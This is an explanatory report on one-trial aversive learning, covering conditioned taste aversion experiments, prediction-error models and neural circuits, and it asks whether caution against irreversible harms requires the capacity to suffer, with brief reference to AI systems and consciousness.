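# One-trial aversive learning, and why catastrophic harms cannot be learned by trial and error

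## What it takes to learn from a harm

One-trial learning is a lasting change in behaviour after a single pairing of a cue or an action with an outcome. The best-known cases are aversive. An animal that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food will often refuse that flavour afterwards, which psychologists call conditioned taste aversion. One electric shock after a tone can make an animal respond to the tone with fear. Most learning in the laboratory takes repeated pairings.

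One-trial learning is fast, but it still begins with an injury. The animal has to eat the bad food once and recover. An animal can't learn to avoid some dangers this way, because the first encounter kills it or does permanent damage. An animal, a person or a machine can be careful about such a harm only if its caution comes from something other than its own experience of that harm.

Nausea, pain and fear feel bad, which raises the question of whether learning from a harm depends on the bad feeling. If it did, something that could not suffer could not learn to be careful, and anyone hoping to build careful machines would have to consider building machines that suffer.

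### Learning from outcomes

The experimental study of learning took shape around 1900. Ivan Pavlov, a Russian physiologist, sounded a metronome before feeding his dogs. After a few repetitions, the dogs had learned that the sound predicted food, and they salivated at the metronome alone. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, studied how animals learn from the results of their own actions. He watched cats solve puzzles by trial and error and concluded that actions with pleasant results become more likely and actions with unpleasant results less likely, which he called the law of effect.

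A cue is a signal that an animal can learn about, and an outcome is an event that matters to it. Textbooks call them the conditioned stimulus and the unconditioned stimulus. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, give the example of a squirrel in a forest. The squirrel hears a ripe fruit hit the ground before a meal, and a branch crack under a predator's weight before an attack. After such experiences, it heads towards the fruit and away from the cracking branch.

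*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts experiments in which Leon Kamin trained rats on one cue until they had nothing more to learn about it, then added a new cue alongside the old one and kept the outcome the same. The rats learned nothing about the new cue, although it came before the outcome every time. This ruled out the long-held view that a cue only has to come shortly before an outcome for an animal to connect the two. Later experimenters found that changing the outcome, for example by making a reward larger or smaller, started the learning up again. On this evidence, learning is driven by prediction error, the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected, so an animal learns nothing from an outcome it fully expects.

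In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, psychologists at Yale, put this into a formula. For a single cue, in the form that Calcagni, Caballero-Garrido and Pellón (2020), in *Behavior Stability and Individual Differences in Pavlovian Extended Conditioning*, use, it reads:

change in V = αβ(λ − V)

V is the strength of the animal's expectation before the trial. λ is the strongest expectation the outcome can support, here 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. α is the salience of the cue, or how strongly it draws attention, and β is the salience of the outcome. Both lie between 0 and 1, and their product is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that one trial corrects.

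If an animal starts with no expectation (V = 0), the outcome always follows the cue (λ = 1) and the learning rate is 0.1, the first trial closes a tenth of the gap between V and λ and raises V to 0.1. The second closes a tenth of the remaining 0.9 and raises V to 0.19, and the steps keep shrinking. After n trials V equals 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so it takes 22 trials to reach 90% of its final value. With a learning rate of 0.5 it takes four trials, and with a learning rate of 0.9 it takes one.

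The same rule covers unlearning. When the cue comes without the outcome, λ drops to 0 and V shrinks by the same fraction, so at a learning rate of 0.9 a single uneventful encounter would cut the expectation from 0.9 to 0.09. (An animal that stays away from the cue never has that encounter.)

This arithmetic describes individual animals only roughly. Calcagni and his co-authors put 32 rats, half of them controls, through 90 sessions with a tone and drops of saccharin solution, 3,960 trials in all. The rule described most of the trained animals well, but a model in which the animal resists learning at first was a better fit for 4 of the 15 left in the analysis. When the same researchers reanalysed another group's data, the rule could fit only 45% of the animals. The smooth learning curve in textbooks is also partly a product of averaging. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning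 curves in neuroscience, group averages hide how quickly many individual animals pass from naive to expert. If twenty animals each improve suddenly but on different trials, their average will rise gradually. One-trial learning may therefore be less unusual than the standard curve makes it seem.

The formula is useful for tracking how a trial changes an expectation, but it does not explain why learning is so much faster from some harms than from others. Setting the learning rate to 0.9 produces one-trial learning, but the formula gives no reason why one pairing should have a rate of 0.9 and another 0.1. It also holds the rate constant, and *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain* points out that a model with a constant rate cannot switch between slow and rapid learning.

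### Which harms leave a learner behind

Within a trial, the cue appears, the animal acts, the outcome follows, and only then does V change. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* makes this explicit in its version of the rule, where a bee's behaviour on any trial reflects the learning from earlier trials because the correction from the present one has not yet taken effect. What an animal learns from a harm can therefore help it only in a later encounter. The harm itself affects whether there is a later encounter and what remains to protect in it.

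| Kind of harm | Example | When the lesson arrives | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and repeatable | A nettle sting | A little after each sting | The learner, with many chances to improve |
| Costly but survivable | A bout of food poisoning | After the illness | The learner, once it has recovered |
| Irreversible though survivable | A lost limb, a deleted archive | After the loss | The learner, but only for what it has left |
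| Fatal | A lethal poison | Too late, or never | Nobody, unless others were watching |

Slow learning is good enough for nettles, because twenty-two stings are only a nuisance and by the end of them the learner's expectation of being stung is nearly complete. A high learning rate is more useful for food poisoning, since twenty-two bouts would seriously endanger the learner's health and one bout usually would not. In both cases the learner has to be harmed once before it can start to learn, and it can withstand that first harm.

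A person who loses a hand to a machine learns what the machine can do, and that knowledge can protect the other hand but cannot restore the lost one. In other cases, the one who learns may not be the one who is harmed. A program that erases the only copy of someone's records is itself unharmed, and even if it never repeats the mistake, the records are still gone. This may well be the more common case for artificial agents. A surgical robot's worst error harms the patient, so the learner's survival does not guarantee that the harm was one worth learning from.

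Circumstances can also move a harm from one row to another. With a backup, for example, a deleted archive can be restored in an afternoon. A harm's row therefore depends on whether the loss can be repaired, not on severity alone.

The computer science paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses "catastrophe" for an error that cannot be repaired. For example, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterward. In this report, a catastrophe is a harm after which the learner cannot recover or cannot use what it learned. This includes every fatal harm, as well as irreversible harms that destroy what mattered. Plaut and his co-authors observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. One common form of this assumption is the periodic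 reset, in which the learner goes back to the start and tries again.

A standard exercise for students of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that trains programs by reward and penalty, shows how a reset lets a program learn from a fall that would otherwise be fatal. R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP* describes a version in which a program has to cross a grid of 4 by 12 squares with a cliff along one edge. The program loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for falling off the cliff, which also returns it to its starting square. It can therefore fall again and again until it learns to keep away from the edge. The reset moves the fall from the last row of the table to the first or second.

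### Avoidance, negative signals and felt aversion

The same exercise helps with the question about suffering, which is hard to discuss when "aversion" means several things.

Avoidance behaviour is the observable act of keeping away from something, whether by an animal or a machine. A negative signal is any internal quantity that lowers the tendency to repeat an action, whether or not it is felt. Felt aversion is a conscious unpleasant state, such as pain, nausea or fear. A person who has just burned a finger has all three, and people seldom need to tell them apart in ordinary life.

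Avoidance, a negative signal and felt aversion can still occur separately. A robot vacuum cleaner with the staircase marked on its map as out of bounds will avoid the stairs without ever receiving a signal of harm. The cliff-walking program does receive a negative signal, since the loss of 100 points lowers its estimate of the step that led over the edge, but there is little reason to think that the program feels aversion. Felt aversion does not always produce avoidance. A patient may feel sick after every dose of a medicine and keep taking it because a stronger motive outweighs the motive to stop.

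The Rescorla–Wagner rule also has no term for how an outcome feels. Sosa and Treviño remark that the associative framework is neutral even on whether the outcome is good or bad, and the same equation applies to the squirrel's fruit and its predator. The missing term is limited evidence that feeling plays no part in learning, because a formula can describe a process correctly and leave out what causes it. The size of β in an animal might depend on how bad the outcome feels, in which case β would already include the feeling's effect on learning.

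Philosophers have begun to describe states that fall between a bare negative signal and a felt one. They call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state its valence. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams 2026), a study of the evidence on language models, defines a functional valenced state as one that plays the causal role of a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, whether or not anyone consciously feels it. Such a state must be positive or negative, come in degrees, and arise by itself in response to events. A negative one must push towards less of whatever is happening. The state must also motivate action aimed at the state itself, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache without treating its cause. The cliff-walker's 100-point penalty is far from meeting these conditions. It makes a certain step less likely, but nothing in the program acts to get rid of the penalty itself.

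*The Pain Axis* (2026), an investigation of pain-like states in language models, makes a similar distinction. If these states function like pain, they might play a part in learning to avoid certain outcomes, whereas suffering plausibly requires conscious experience.

### The claim that caution requires suffering

With these distinctions in hand, the argument that a careful agent must be able to suffer comes out as follows:

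1. Animals become cautious through harms that they have undergone.
2. Those harms teach because they feel bad.
3. So a thing that cannot feel bad cannot become cautious.

Each premise is open to doubt. The first is false as a general statement if caution can come from something other than the learner's own injuries. The fatal harms in the table suggest that it needs to, since no living animal has learned about those by undergoing them. The premise about feeling is false if a negative signal can teach without being felt. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if no other mechanism could do the same job in a system built differently from an animal.

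What it takes to learn from a harm matters to people who want artificial agents to be careful but don't want to create anything that suffers. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that nobody can confidently tell whether an artificial system is conscious, and that developers can avoid the problem by not building systems with valenced states (states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious). A system without such states could not suffer, even if it were conscious.

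McClelland acknowledges that advanced AI may need an architecture with valenced states, in which case his policy would mean giving up what such systems could offer. He calls whether it needs one a difficult empirical question, leaves it open, and puts the burden of proof on the critic.

Caution gives a critic a promising way to try to meet that burden. If only a creature with something like pain can be careful in an operating theatre, McClelland's policy rules out the machines that hospitals would most want. The strength of this objection depends on which of the things called aversion is necessary for caution. If caution requires felt aversion, or the full role that Williams describes, the critic has a case. If a number that goes down is enough, the critic would have to show that such a number already counts as valence, and then the policy would ban the cliff-walking program too.

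## How one bout of illness teaches an animal to avoid a food

During the Second World War, the British zoologist Charles Elton and his colleagues tried using poisoned bait to get rid of the rats and mice in foxholes and on beachheads. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015) recounts that the rodents often ate enough to become very ill but too little to die. Once they recovered, they stopped eating the bait. Julian Rzóska, one of the investigators, surmised that the animals had connected their illness with the food that contained the poison. Researchers called this avoidance bait shyness.

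### Garcia's radiation studies

The American psychologist John Garcia came across the same effect by accident. In 1951 he left graduate school at Berkeley for the US Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory in San Francisco, where he studied the effects of radiation on rats. Low doses made little difference to most of what he and his colleagues measured. However, *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) reports that the rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where their water came in plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass.

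The rats might have come to dislike either the chamber or a faint taste of plastic. Garcia, who disliked coffee from plastic cups, informally tested the taste explanation by swapping the bottles, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Why does your tummy hurt*. The rats kept avoiding the plastic bottles, even in their home cages.

He and his colleagues then gave rats a solution with an obvious taste, sweet saccharin, while exposing them to gamma radiation. In later tests, these rats drank far less saccharin than rats that had drunk it without radiation. A single pairing produced an aversion that lasted for over a month. The rats seldom avoided the compartment where they had received the radiation, an early sign that animals associate illness more readily with tastes than with places, sights or sounds.

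Most laboratories now use lithium chloride, a salt that upsets the gut, instead of radiation. *Taste Processing* (Molero-Chamizo and Rivera-Urbina, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Experimenters first restrict the animals' water for some days so that the animals all drink at the same time. On the day of conditioning, the experimenters offer a new taste in place of water and inject lithium chloride about 20 minutes later. After giving the animals a day to recover, they offer the taste again, alone or next to plain water, and measure how much the animals drink.

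The day of recovery also helps researchers interpret the test, because a rat that has just been ill is wary of any new flavour, even one it never tasted before the illness. Domjan and Van Miller found that rats drank less of an unfamiliar saccharin solution if they had been injected with lithium chloride 35 minutes before the test, but not if they had been injected six hours before. A rat that still refuses a flavour days after its illness has therefore learned something about that flavour, because the general wariness has passed by then.

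### Hours between the meal and the illness

Radiation sickness and food poisoning take time to develop, so Garcia and his colleagues tested how long after a drink rats could become ill and still learn to avoid it. They gave rats saccharin, then waited for various lengths of time before injecting them with a drug that causes nausea. Garcia (1981) recalled that delays of up to 30 minutes had little effect on the strength of the aversion, and American Scientist reports that the rats still learned when injected 75 minutes after drinking. Two journals at first rejected their paper.

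Other researchers soon tested much longer delays. *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday* (Spector, 2019) describes a 1967 experiment in which Smith and his student David Roll let thirsty rats drink saccharin for 20 minutes. Separate groups received X-rays half an hour, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours later, and control groups went through the same routine without X-rays. When the rats could then choose between saccharin and water for two days, even the 12-hour group avoided the saccharin somewhat, though the statistical evidence for that group was borderline. With sugar water instead of saccharin, the longest delay that produced an aversion was 6 hours. Spector suspects that saccharin's slight bitterness makes it easier to learn about, but nobody has settled the matter.

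The method of making the animals ill does not seem to be critical. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin spun rats on a turntable, and the rats then avoided saccharin they had drunk as much as nine hours before being spun. Domjan writes that nobody has found learning across gaps of even four to six hours in any other situation.

These results contradicted what psychologists took to be a law. Experimenters who paired lights and tones with food or shock had found little or no learning once the gap exceeded a few seconds, and they concluded that cue and outcome had to be close together in time. The rule is sensible, because a lot can happen in a few hours. A rat that drinks saccharin at noon and falls ill at six has walked about, groomed itself, slept and perhaps drunk some water in between. If closeness in time decided what the rat learned, it should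 avoid whatever it did just before it fell ill, not the saccharin.

Kamin's rats learned nothing about a cue that came just before the outcome, which showed that closeness in time is not enough for learning. Taste aversion showed that it is not always necessary either. The Rescorla–Wagner rule does little to explain this because it has no term for the delay. It could represent a longer gap only as a lower learning rate, without explaining why the rate is lower.

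Garcia's own explanation was evolutionary. Many toxins act only after the gut has absorbed them, so an animal that could connect only events a few seconds apart would rarely learn which food had poisoned it. This is plausible, and it fits another of his experiments, in which he gave saccharin to rats short of the vitamin thiamine and then injected them with thiamine. The rats later drank more saccharin, and delaying the injection by 30 minutes again made little difference. The tolerance for delay therefore seems to be a feature of learning how food affects the body, whether it helps or harms.

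### New flavours and familiar ones

If timing does not single out the food that caused the illness, the animal relies heavily on novelty to choose among the foods it has eaten. Spector notes that an animal that eats a familiar food and a new one close together and then becomes nauseous will avoid the new one afterwards.

A few safe drinks of a new flavour make it much harder to establish an aversion to that flavour later, an effect that psychologists call latent inhibition. The Rescorla–Wagner rule also gets this result wrong. When an animal drinks a new flavour and stays well, it expected nothing (V = 0) and nothing happened (λ = 0). The prediction error is zero, so under the rule the animal should later learn about the flavour as fast as if it had never tasted it. Either the flavour's salience (α) falls as it becomes familiar, or the animal learns that the flavour is safe, which the rule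 cannot represent.

### What the illness signal does in the brain

Neuroscientists at Princeton used the difference between new and familiar flavours to study how the brain links a flavour to illness that comes later. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) let mice drink grape Kool-Aid sweetened with saccharin. Some of the mice had never tasted it, and others had drunk it on each of the previous four days. Thirty minutes after the drink, the researchers injected all the mice with lithium chloride. Two days later, they offered the mice a choice between the flavour and plain water. The mice for which the flavour had been new strongly avoided it, while those that already knew it still preferred it to water.

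The researchers then mapped activity across the whole brain after the drink, during the illness, and when the mice tasted the flavour again. Recently active neurons produce a protein called FOS. The team made the brains transparent and labelled this protein, which let them count around 260,000 active neurons per mouse and locate each one in a standard brain atlas.

Both groups of mice had tasted the same drink, but it activated different brain regions depending on whether the flavour was new or familiar. The new flavour activated areas that process taste and smell, along with parts of the amygdala, which is important for learning about threats. The familiar flavour mainly activated other regions, especially the lateral septum. Activity in the lateral septum appears to interfere with learning to avoid a flavour, because mice did not learn to avoid a new one if the researchers artificially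 activated this region while they drank it.

Only a network of regions in the amygdala responded more to the new flavour than to the familiar one at all three stages. The difference was clearest in the central amygdala. The flavour's effect there was still detectable during the illness half an hour later and during the test days later, so the amygdala was a likely place for the brain to link flavour with illness.

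The illness signal reaches the central amygdala from CGRP neurons, a group of hindbrain cells named after a molecule they produce. Zimmerman and colleagues modified these neurons to respond to light, so that they could turn the signal on and off within seconds. Activating the neurons 30 minutes after the drink, instead of giving lithium chloride, also produced an aversion to a new flavour but not to a familiar one.

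A FOS map is a snapshot of one animal's brain, so it cannot show how a cell's activity changed between the drink and the illness. Several mechanisms could have produced the same maps. The neurons that responded to the flavour might have kept firing for the whole half hour, or they might have stopped until the illness signal reactivated them. The illness signal might also have activated a separate set of neurons, which became part of the memory of the flavour only later.

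Researchers implanted fine probes in the central amygdala of mice and recorded about 140 neurons per mouse. The mice drank from two spouts, one with water and one with a new flavour. Straight after the mice drank, the researchers moved them to a different chamber, so that nothing in the first chamber could keep the memory of the flavour active. The new flavour activated 34% of the recorded neurons and water activated 11%. In a separate experiment, a familiar flavour activated 17%.

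The recordings showed that almost all neurons in the central amygdala became less active once the mice stopped drinking, including those that had responded to the flavour. This ruled out the simplest explanation for that region, which is that the flavour neurons keep firing until the illness arrives. The two signals would then overlap, and the brain could link them as it links a tone and a shock a second apart.

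Half an hour later, the researchers stimulated the CGRP neurons in bursts. Each burst reactivated the flavour neurons but had little effect on the neurons that had responded to water. The team also trained a statistical model to recognise, from the combined activity of all the recorded cells, whether a mouse was drinking the flavour, drinking water or doing neither. During the bursts, when the mice were not drinking anything, the model repeatedly detected the pattern for the flavour and rarely the pattern for water.

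Lithium chloride had the same effect as the light. In mice without working CGRP neurons, it did not preferentially activate the flavour neurons, and the mice learned less well.

The probes stayed in place, so the team could record many of the same neurons when the mice tasted the flavour again. The flavour neurons that had responded most strongly to the illness signal now responded more strongly to the flavour. Neurons that had not initially responded to the flavour did not change in this way, which counts against the idea that illness recruits a separate set of cells. When a flavour had no bad consequences, the response to it faded over repeated drinks and became similar to the response to water.

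The flavour neurons must still differ from their neighbours in some way during the quiet half hour, or the illness signal could not affect them selectively. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from an enzyme, protein kinase A, whose activity in the central amygdala rose for tens of seconds after a new flavour but hardly rose after a familiar one. The enzyme can set off slower changes that make a neuron easier to excite, so it might leave a chemical tag on the cells that a new flavour has just activated. The researchers did not show that such a tag lasts for 30 minutes, let alone for the hours after which Smith and Roll's rats could still learn the aversion.

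The evidence that reactivation causes the learning is also indirect. Removing the CGRP neurons disrupted both reactivation and learning, but it removed much of the illness signal too. A more direct test would block the reactivation of the flavour neurons and leave the rest of the signal intact. The mice also had only one new flavour, with water as the comparison, so it is still unclear how precisely the mechanism would pick out one of several new foods from the same meal.

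### A second circuit, for solid food

Most experiments on taste aversion use liquids, but Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used solid food in *A midbrain circuit for high-fat-food induced conditioned taste aversion*. Hungry mice strongly preferred high-fat food to ordinary chow. The researchers let them eat the high-fat food for 30 minutes, then immediately made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. The next day the mice ate much less of the high-fat food, but their appetite for chow was unchanged.

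The researchers silenced four candidate brain regions, one at a time, on the day of the injection. The mice failed to develop the aversion only when the silenced region was the median raphe, in the midbrain. Stimulating a group of excitatory neurons in this region while the mice ate produced an aversion without lithium chloride, both to high-fat food and to sugar water.

Stimulating the median raphe neurons 30 minutes before or after the meal had no effect, whereas stimulating CGRP neurons at Princeton taught mice to avoid a drink they had consumed half an hour earlier. One possible reason is that the two signals play different roles. Mice also moved away from a part of their enclosure where the researchers stimulated the median raphe neurons, so the stimulation may be immediately unpleasant rather than act as a delayed signal from the gut. Zhan and colleagues did not test this. They used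 only male mice, mostly five to seven per group. Because they gave the lithium chloride straight after the meal, their work adds a region to the circuit but does little to explain how animals cope with long delays.

### Ice cream before chemotherapy

Researchers cannot easily make people ill for an experiment, so Ilene Bernstein, a psychologist at the University of Washington, studied children whose chemotherapy would make them feel sick anyway. She paired that illness with a new food, an ice cream called Mapletoff that tasted of maple and black walnut. Her 1978 study was the first to pair a taste with illness experimentally in people, according to *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans* (Roitman, 2022).

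One group of children ate Mapletoff ice cream 15 to 60 minutes before receiving a drug that causes nausea or vomiting. A second group received the same kind of drug but played with a toy beforehand instead. The remaining children ate the ice cream and then received either a drug that does not upset the stomach or no drug at all. Two to four weeks later, Bernstein offered the children a choice between Mapletoff and a toy.

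*The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics*, a systematic review by Curtis, Tan and colleagues (2024), gives the results. Of the children who had eaten Mapletoff before becoming sick, 21% chose it again. Of those who had been sick without eating it, 67% chose it, so the treatment had not simply put the children off ice cream. Of those who had eaten it without becoming sick, 73% chose it, so the children had not simply tired of the flavour. Some months later, Bernstein let the children choose between Mapletoff and Hawaiian Delight, another unusual ice cream. Those who had become sick after eating Mapletoff ate as much ice cream in total as the others, but less of it was Mapletoff.

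The study was small, with 41 children in three groups, so 21% corresponds to about three children. Curtis and colleagues gave it the lowest of their three quality ratings, with poor marks for the selection of subjects, blinding and statistical analysis. Still, the gap between 21% and roughly 70% is large, and it is what we would expect from the experiments on rats. *Development of food aversions during illness* (Bernstein, 1994) reports similar results with adult patients.

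Such aversions are common outside hospitals too. In one survey that Bernstein cites, 38% of people aged from 6 to over 60 remembered at least one food aversion. In two surveys of college students, the figures were 57% and 65%. She suggests that the students' first experiences of getting drunk may explain some of the difference.

### Where the learning goes wrong

The children avoided the Mapletoff ice cream even though it was the drug that had made them sick. An animal in the wild would usually be right to connect a new food with the illness that follows it, but the mechanism relies on the two occurring together, whether or not the food caused the illness. Knowing the cause doesn't seem to prevent the aversion. Bernstein writes that people develop strong aversions after chemotherapy or stomach flu even when they know the food was not responsible.

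The mistake can be harmful if it keeps happening. Bernstein's group gave a new diet to rats with growing tumours. After ten days the rats ate much less than healthy ones and strongly disliked the diet. When the researchers offered them a different food, they ate nearly twice as much. Much of their apparent general loss of appetite was an aversion to the one food available while they were ill.

Familiar foods are much less likely to become targets, so doctors can help protect a patient's normal diet by giving an unfamiliar food before treatment. Familiarity alone does not protect the diet completely. In a later study of 84 children, published in 1982, Bernstein found aversions to foods in the normal diet in 62.5% of those whose chemotherapy upset the stomach and in 35.4% of those whose treatment did not. When children ate an unusual ice cream before treatment, this difference disappeared.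 The ice cream served as a scapegoat, and the children went on eating the foods they needed. *Incidence and impact of food aversions among patients with cancer*, a one-year survey of outpatients, cites several later studies in which patients given a new food within an hour before treatment developed an aversion only to that food.

For an animal in the wild, the same bias can be dangerous. A food that has been safe a hundred times may still make the animal ill, for example because it has spoiled. The Princeton mice that knew the grape flavour went on preferring it after it had preceded an illness, so if the drink had really been poisonous, they could have been poisoned again. If an animal also tried something new on the day the familiar food went bad, it could make two mistakes, giving up the harmless new food and returning to the dangerous familiar one.

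Molero-Chamizo and Rivera-Urbina note that a taste aversion can also extinguish, or wear off, if the animal tastes the flavour again without getting ill. This is useful when the food did not cause the original illness, but the animal has to eat the food again to find out. Thirsty laboratory animals with only one bottle have a strong reason to drink from it. A wild rat with other things to eat may never try the food again, so its aversion can outlast any danger.

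An animal can learn this way only if it survives the first dose. Garcia and his successors chose doses of radiation and lithium chloride that would leave the rats alive for a test two days later. The bait that Elton's rodents ate was meant to kill them, and they survived because they had eaten only a little of it.

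## Why some dangers are learned more easily than others

Garcia's irradiated rats avoided saccharin for weeks but seldom avoided the compartment where the radiation had made them ill. Rats may notice tastes more than places, in which case taste should be the better cue whatever the punishment, or they may link taste specifically with illness. In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966), Garcia and his colleague Robert Koelling reported an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations.

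### Bright-noisy water and tasty water

A rat can see a light or hear a noise at any time, but it usually tastes something only when it eats or drinks. To make the cues comparable, Garcia and Koelling wired a drinking spout so that the rat's licks set off a light and a clicking noise. They called this water "bright-noisy" and flavoured water "tasty". During training, thirsty rats drank water that was bright, noisy and tasty, and the experimenters punished them for drinking it. They later tested the rats with bright-noisy water and tasty water separately, to see which the rats had learned to avoid.

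Garcia and Koelling used groups of 10 rats and four punishments. Two of these, X-rays and lithium chloride, made the rats ill. The other two were electric shocks, one immediate and one delayed. The delayed shock was a fairer comparison with illness, which also comes after a delay.

The rats that had been ill avoided the tasty water but kept drinking the bright-noisy water. The shocked rats did the opposite.

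Taste can't simply be the stronger cue for a rat if light and noise work better when the punishment is a shock. An experiment that used only illness couldn't have ruled out that explanation. A difference in the strength of the punishments doesn't explain the results either, because a harsher punishment should make the rats avoid both kinds of water more.

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, two cues that appear together share a prediction error, and the expectation attached to each cue changes by αβ times that error, where α is the cue's salience and β is the outcome's. Because β and the error are the same for both cues, the ratio of what the animal learns about each depends only on the cues' own saliences. If taste is three times as salient as the light and noise, a rat that starts with no expectations should learn three times as much about the taste, whether the experimenter uses illness or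 shock. No choice of saliences can explain why the rats learned more about the taste after illness but more about the light and noise after shock. The rule can reproduce this result only if each pairing of a cue with an outcome has its own learning rate.

Psychologists use the term "selective association" for this tendency to link some cues more easily with certain outcomes than with others. Domjan notes that the experiment shows as much about how rats link sights and sounds with shock as about how they link taste with illness, though people often think it shows something special about taste and illness.

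Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia recalled in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* that some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. After shock, the rats avoided pellets of a certain size, and after illness they avoided pellets with a certain taste. Seligman (1980) reported in *This Week's Citation Classic* that one major learning theorist still thought Garcia's findings no more likely than "bird droppings in a cuckoo clock".

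### The missing control groups

Taste aversions can form in one trial, but the rats in the 1966 experiment went through three punished trials with X-rays or five with lithium. The experiment also had no control groups. Every rat got the cues and the punishment together, so there was no way to tell how rats would have behaved after the same punishment without the pairing.

This matters because a punishment can change an animal's reactions without teaching it anything about the cue. A rat that has recently been ill is wary of any new flavour, and one that has just had a shock may be jumpy about any flash of light. Psychologists call this sensitisation. In 1976 Rescorla and Peter Holland suggested that it might be selective, with shock making rats more sensitive to sights and sounds, and illness to tastes. The punishment on one trial could then draw the rat's attention to the matching cue on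 the next, which might produce the crossed result without any selective association.

Garcia was impatient with such objections and said in an award lecture that he was "sick of pseudoconditioning". He argued that if illness makes a rat wary of tastes but not of flashes, the sensitisation is itself evidence of a bias in the rat's brain. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the rats in the experiment had learned a connection or had only become more wary.

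Domjan and Van Miller's finding that illness briefly makes rats wary of new flavours came from a test of this idea. To see whether shock has a similar effect on reactions to lights and noises, they let some rats get used to a spout that made a noise when licked, and others to a spout that turned on a light. They then shocked the rats and offered them both spouts. The rats avoided whichever cue was new to them if the shock came immediately before the test, but not if it came five minutes before. In a third experiment, shock did not make rats warier of a taste, and illness did not make them warier of lights and noises. Rescorla and Holland were therefore right about the effect, but it was short-lived.

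The obvious way to stop one trial from affecting the next is to give each rat only one trial. Domjan says that nobody tried this until 1981, although everyone in the field knew that rats could learn a taste aversion in a single trial. Miller and Domjan also had to make sure that the punishment was not affecting the test itself, so they gave every punished rat both a shock and an illness, with only one of them straight after the cue.

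| Cue on day 1 | Straight after the cue | Day 2 | Result on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Illness | Shock | No sign of learning |
| Light | Shock | Illness | Almost complete avoidance |
| Light | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | Comparison group |
| Saccharin | Illness | Shock | Almost complete avoidance |
| Saccharin | Shock | Illness | No sign of learning |
| Saccharin | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | Comparison group |

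On the three days in between, the experimenters tried to extinguish any fear of the place itself. On day 6, the rats could drink either from a spout that produced their cue or from one with plain water. By then all four punished groups had had one shock and one illness, so general wariness could not explain why only two of them avoided their cue. A single pairing produced measurable avoidance only when the cue and the punishment matched.

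Miller later found the same pattern in behaviour other than drinking. Rats that had learned to connect a noise with shock froze when they heard it, while rats that had learned to connect a taste with illness gaped, wiped their chins and shook their heads.

The evidence is convincing but comes from few laboratories. By Domjan's count in 2015, there were about three thousand reports on taste aversion, but fewer than a dozen tested both kinds of cue with both kinds of punishment, and he and his colleagues had written five of those. Animals can also learn the mismatched pairings. Rats, for example, can come to avoid a taste that precedes a shock, but experimenters have had to use very different conditions to show it.

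### Rats a day old

An adult rat might have learned from its many meals that tastes predict how its gut will feel, and from other experience that sights and sounds predict what happens to its skin. Domjan and his colleagues tested this explanation on rats too young to have much experience, first at five days old and then at one day old.

One-day-old rats cannot see or hear, so the researchers replaced the light and noise with the feel of smooth cardboard and put saccharin solution into the pups' mouths as the taste. Illness made the pups avoid only the saccharin, and shock made them avoid only the cardboard, the same bias found in adults. Domjan concludes that this bias probably has a strong genetic basis, though experience in the womb remains a possibility.

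The one-day-old pups learned to avoid saccharin only if the injection came immediately, and a delay of 30 minutes was too long. One theory of how a rat can connect a drink at noon with an illness at six is that nothing else that happens in the afternoon competes with the drink, because walking about and grooming are not tastes. If that were the full explanation, the pups should have managed a long delay too. Learning across long delays develops later, at about the same time as other forms of working memory.

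### How a taste can make other cues effective

A strong bias towards taste means that an animal may have to bite a bad food again to recognise it. Experiments from Garcia's laboratory suggest how some animals avoid this. When his student Linda Brett made hawks ill after they had eaten a black mouse, they refused black and white mice alike, so the colour had not helped them. When the black mouse also tasted different, the hawks backed away from the next black mouse on sight but readily ate white ones.

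Garcia reports that rats learned to avoid an odour if illness followed at once, but not if it followed 30 minutes later. When the odour came with a distinctive taste, they learned to avoid the odour alone even after a two-hour delay. A single illness can therefore teach an animal to avoid a food by its smell, before touching it. Kamin found nearly the opposite effect, since his rats learned nothing about a new cue when they already had a good one.

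### Seligman's preparedness thesis

One evening in 1966, the psychologist Martin Seligman ate steak with sauce béarnaise, and about six hours later he started vomiting. He found out that stomach flu was going around and knew the sauce was not to blame, but it still tasted foul to him. His aversion had lasted 13 years when he wrote about it in 1980. He developed no aversion to steak or to the white plates he had eaten from.

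Seligman would not have expected any of this from the conditioning experiments he knew. Garcia's paper came out within weeks of the dinner. In his 1970 article *On the generality of the laws of learning*, Seligman attacked the assumption that an animal can associate any two events equally well.

Seligman proposed a continuum instead. Evolution has left animals prepared for some associations, which they learn readily, unprepared for others, which take more work, and contraprepared for the rest, which they learn with great difficulty or not at all. The abstract of the article's Spanish edition, *Sobre la generalidad de las leyes del aprendizaje*, gives examples. Rats are prepared to connect tastes with illness and contraprepared to connect tastes with shock. Pigeons will learn to peck a key for grain even when pecking doesn't affect whether the grain comes. Cats have trouble learning to lick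 themselves to escape, and dogs do not learn to yawn for food.

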